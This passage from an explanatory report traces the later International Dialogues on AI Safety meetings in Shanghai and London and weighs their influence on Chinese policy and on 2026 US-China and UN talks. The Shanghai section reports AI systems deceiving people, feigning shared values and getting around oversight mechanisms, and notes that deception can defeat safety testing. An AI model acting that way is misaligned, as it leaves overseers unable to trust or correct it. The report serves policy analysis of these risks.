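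The proposals are also vague, which is a bigger problem for a government that wants to act on them. Futurism noted that the signatories did not say whether the new international body would belong to the United Nations. They also did not say which states would join it, how it would make decisions or, most importantly, where the early-warning thresholds would be set. In April 2026, the signatories of the series' London statement, which appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), were still asking governments and developers to set such thresholds for cyberattacks.

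## What did the series do after Venice, and is there evidence that it had influence?

Two more meetings followed, in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026. The best evidence of the series' influence comes from China, where four people who signed the Venice statement helped build the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. One of that body's documents closely resembles the statement. This evidence falls well short of showing that a government adopted a policy because of the dialogues.

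### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025. The Safe AI Forum organised it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Andrew Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director, Zhou Bowen, took part. Its subject was AI systems that deceive their makers or escape human control.

In Beijing the signatories had treated deception as something to prevent, but in Shanghai they wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", according to IDAIS, and gave examples. This fell short of saying that a system had crossed a red line, because the Beijing line on deception covers only systems that can consistently mislead people about the other four red lines. But the evidence had changed since 2024. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren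 and Guest, 2025) cites reports from Anthropic and OpenAI of systems that deceived people to achieve a goal, pretended to share human values or got around the mechanisms meant to oversee them.

The signatories said developers should have to test advanced models rigorously, red-team them (let people try to make them misbehave), and monitor them before and after release. They asked countries to agree on "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and ways of checking compliance. They also asked researchers to work on systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safeguards to a finished system.

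Much of this came from the Beijing and Venice meetings. The call for safety by design matters because more testing does little against a model that can deceive its testers. Monitoring after release helps somewhat, since a model would have to keep up the deception for much longer.

The scientists then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and executives of Chinese technology companies. IDAIS does not name these officials and executives or report what they thought of it.

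The IDAIS list for Shanghai has 32 signatories. Two of them, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under China's industry ministry, and hold posts in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which the ministry guides. Before the meeting, the Alliance had published safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Few signatories were in a better position to take the requests to Chinese developers. But the meeting can't have led to the earlier commitments, which Singer and colleagues describe as China's version of the ones that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.

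Two leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI, the partner for the 2024 Beijing meeting, signed in Venice, but nobody from the academy appears on the Shanghai list. By then the United States had put the academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. That may have made the academy an awkward partner for an American non-profit, but neither side has explained the absence.

### London, April 2026

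The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group. The group's director, Robert Trager, had signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Tsinghua University reports that Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the statement from this meeting.

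In London, the signatories wrote mainly about criminals, terrorists and lone individuals using AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. The earlier statements had covered both misuse and loss of control, and Shanghai had concentrated on loss of control. The London signatories predicted that within a year such people, even with very few resources, would have some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. This forecast is unusually specific for the series, and its one-year period ends in April 2027.

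The proposals were also more practical. For cyberattacks, governments and developers would agree on a level of capability that triggers testing before release. If a model reached it, the developer might have to delay the release and give trusted defenders early access, so they could fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers had the same tool. After release, the developer would check the identity of people using the most dangerous capabilities and watch for misuse. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" to set the thresholds and delays because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough.

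For biology, they asked governments to require companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to screen all orders. They also asked developers to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They reasoned that a developer can withdraw access to a model on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. They acknowledged that filtering the data would only slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

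Open-weight models are a sensitive subject for a joint Chinese and Western statement because many of the leading developers are Chinese. In February 2025 Fu Ying, who had signed in Venice, publicly disagreed with Bengio about them. Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. The London text says that delaying release is "particularly important" for the most advanced open-weight models, a substantial point for Yao and Zhang to have endorsed, though it does not call for a ban.

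Tsinghua AIR printed the statement in English and Chinese, and the two versions again differ. The English version gives the stakes as "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation gives them as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Neither Tsinghua account mentions a presentation to officials.

### The five meetings compared

| Meeting | Local partner | Who heard the statement | Main request |
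|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Ditchley Foundation | No presentation reported | Register and audit advanced models |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Chinese officials and chief executives | Five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | International policy experts | Emergency agreements and safety cases |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chinese officials and executives | Red lines that countries can verify |
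| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | No presentation reported | Joint defence against AI-enabled attacks |

Both times the group met in China, it presented its work to Chinese officials and executives, and in Venice it presented to an international audience. There is no record of a similar session with serving American officials. That is a weakness in a series that wants the two governments to cooperate, though the scientists may have briefed them privately.

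Governance experts had taken part since the series began at Ditchley, before the Venice meeting. Gillian Hadfield signed the first four statements. The Ditchley signatories also included Karine Perset of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and Sana Khareghani, a former head of the British government's Office for AI.

The requests developed fairly logically until London. The signatories first called for red lines, then listed them, proposed how to enforce them and asked for ways to verify them. The London requests were partly a response to AI systems becoming much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. But the signatories presented this development as part of the same problem, and warned that loss of control could follow if the world was equally slow to prepare for it.

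### Have governments used the statements?

The boldest claim of influence comes from Ya-Qin Zhang, who said in FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice results, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, that the series' statements had been "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, in writing policies and regulations. The announcement gives no examples, and because Zhang is a convener speaking in the organiser's own press release, the claim needs other support. Zhang must have meant the Ditchley and Beijing statements, because the Venice statement had only just been written.

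Zhang is well placed to know what Chinese officials read, and governments do not always cite their sources. Still, being cited or discussed is different from having a proposal adopted as policy. The International Telecommunication Union's 2025 governance report mentions the dialogues, which shows that people at a United Nations agency know about the series, but not that any government has acted on its proposals.

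Researchers have also discussed the Venice statement's headline idea, that AI safety is a global public good. In a March 2025 paper on the subject, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raised the worry that the label could dilute accountability, because a company may find it easier to leave safety to others if everyone is responsible for it. The Venice signatories guarded against this to some extent by putting the burden on developers to prove that their systems are safe. The paper is not evidence that the statement reached a wider audience, though, since Trager, who runs the Initiative, had signed it.

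The phrase was already in use in China before the Venice meeting. Singer and colleagues note that Xue Lan was the lead drafter of a paper from several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. The paper is dated July 2024, two months before the meeting. The Ditchley signatories had used the phrase even earlier, but Xue was not one of them. It is therefore hard to say whether Chinese experts got the idea from the dialogues or brought it to them.

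The same difficulty affects the more important case, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues studied it through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Communist Party documents. They profile four people who helped build it: Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi. All four signed the Venice statement. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which co-hosted the launch, became a partner in the Shanghai dialogue five months later.

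A document that CnAISDA shared at the launch calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Both ideas are central to the Beijing and Venice statements. One sentence in the document also shares much of its wording with the Chinese text of the Venice statement that Tsinghua AIR published. Both say that the international community's positive first steps show that cooperation on AI safety is possible even amid geopolitical tension. The CnAISDA document gives "various consensuses formed within the scientific community" as an example of those steps, but doesn't name IDAIS.

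It seems likely that somebody working on the CnAISDA document knew the Venice text well. But some of the same people were involved in both, so they may just have been repeating their own views. The two language versions differ here too. Only the English version, which is for foreign readers, includes the more technical proposal of "thresholds", while the Chinese version refers more generally to giving early warning about dangerous systems.

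Even if the dialogues shaped the document, that would not make it Chinese government policy. Fu said CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish its exact relationship to the state. At the time of their study, CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and did not test models itself. They thought the Party probably supported it more to take part in global discussions than out of worry about catastrophic risks.

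They also give IDAIS a fairly small role, listing the Ditchley statement among several international influences but tracing CnAISDA's international origins to the government summit at Bletchley Park and the British and American safety institutes announced there. The study isn't entirely independent of the series, because Guest wrote the 2023 guide to AI safety dialogues with Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum, and the president of Carnegie, which published the study, signed the Venice statement. If anything, those connections would give the authors a reason to credit the dialogues with more influence than they did.

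Chinese leaders have also used language that recalls the Venice proposals. In April 2025 a study session of the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi Jinping asked for much the same in 2026, along with measures to "forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. Singer and colleagues think the experts behind CnAISDA may have influenced the leadership's thinking, which would be a plausible indirect route for the dialogues' ideas. However, MIRI dates China's willingness to discuss global AI governance to at least 2017, and any government would obviously want warning and emergency systems.

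### Official talks in 2026

Xiao (2026) writes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety") that the American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for two years. Xi and Donald Trump agreed to resume them when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xiao Qian, who argued for the talks to continue, holds posts at two Tsinghua centres, one led by Fu Ying and the other by Xue Lan. Someone with ties to the scientists' circle therefore took part in the public debate about the talks, but that is not evidence that the circle brought them about.

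News reports give different starting points for the new dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China and the United States held a first discussion in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with another round of dialogue in November. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the dialogue had begun.

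The incident channel is the part most like the Venice statement, and it would answer Hadfield's question about whom to call for the two governments involved. But it connects only two countries, whereas the Venice signatories wanted a body to bring together many national authorities. Xinhua's announcement does not mention the scientists' dialogues.

The signatories wanted states to keep cooperation on safety separate from their competition over AI, but the September discussion was part of a negotiation that also dealt with tariffs. Former American officials have defended the talks on grounds of national interest, arguing that Washington would learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Governments can have good reasons to talk about AI safety without regarding it as a global public good.

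Singapore has taken an approach closer to that of the dialogues. In May 2026 it organised its second international scientific exchange on AI safety, partly to encourage governments and companies to invest more in safety research. Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang and Xue were on the steering committee, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). All five had signed the Venice statement, but they are prominent enough that Singapore's government might well have chosen them anyway.

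The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* records delegations from 163 countries. A UN scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs presented a report. In the written consultations beforehand, most groups ranked safety first. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop the skills and infrastructure to use and govern AI. The United States sent working-level officials, and its speaker emphasised economic growth and AI adoption.

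In September, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) found that governments and companies still disagreed about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. By November, new co-chairs were planning the second Global Dialogue.
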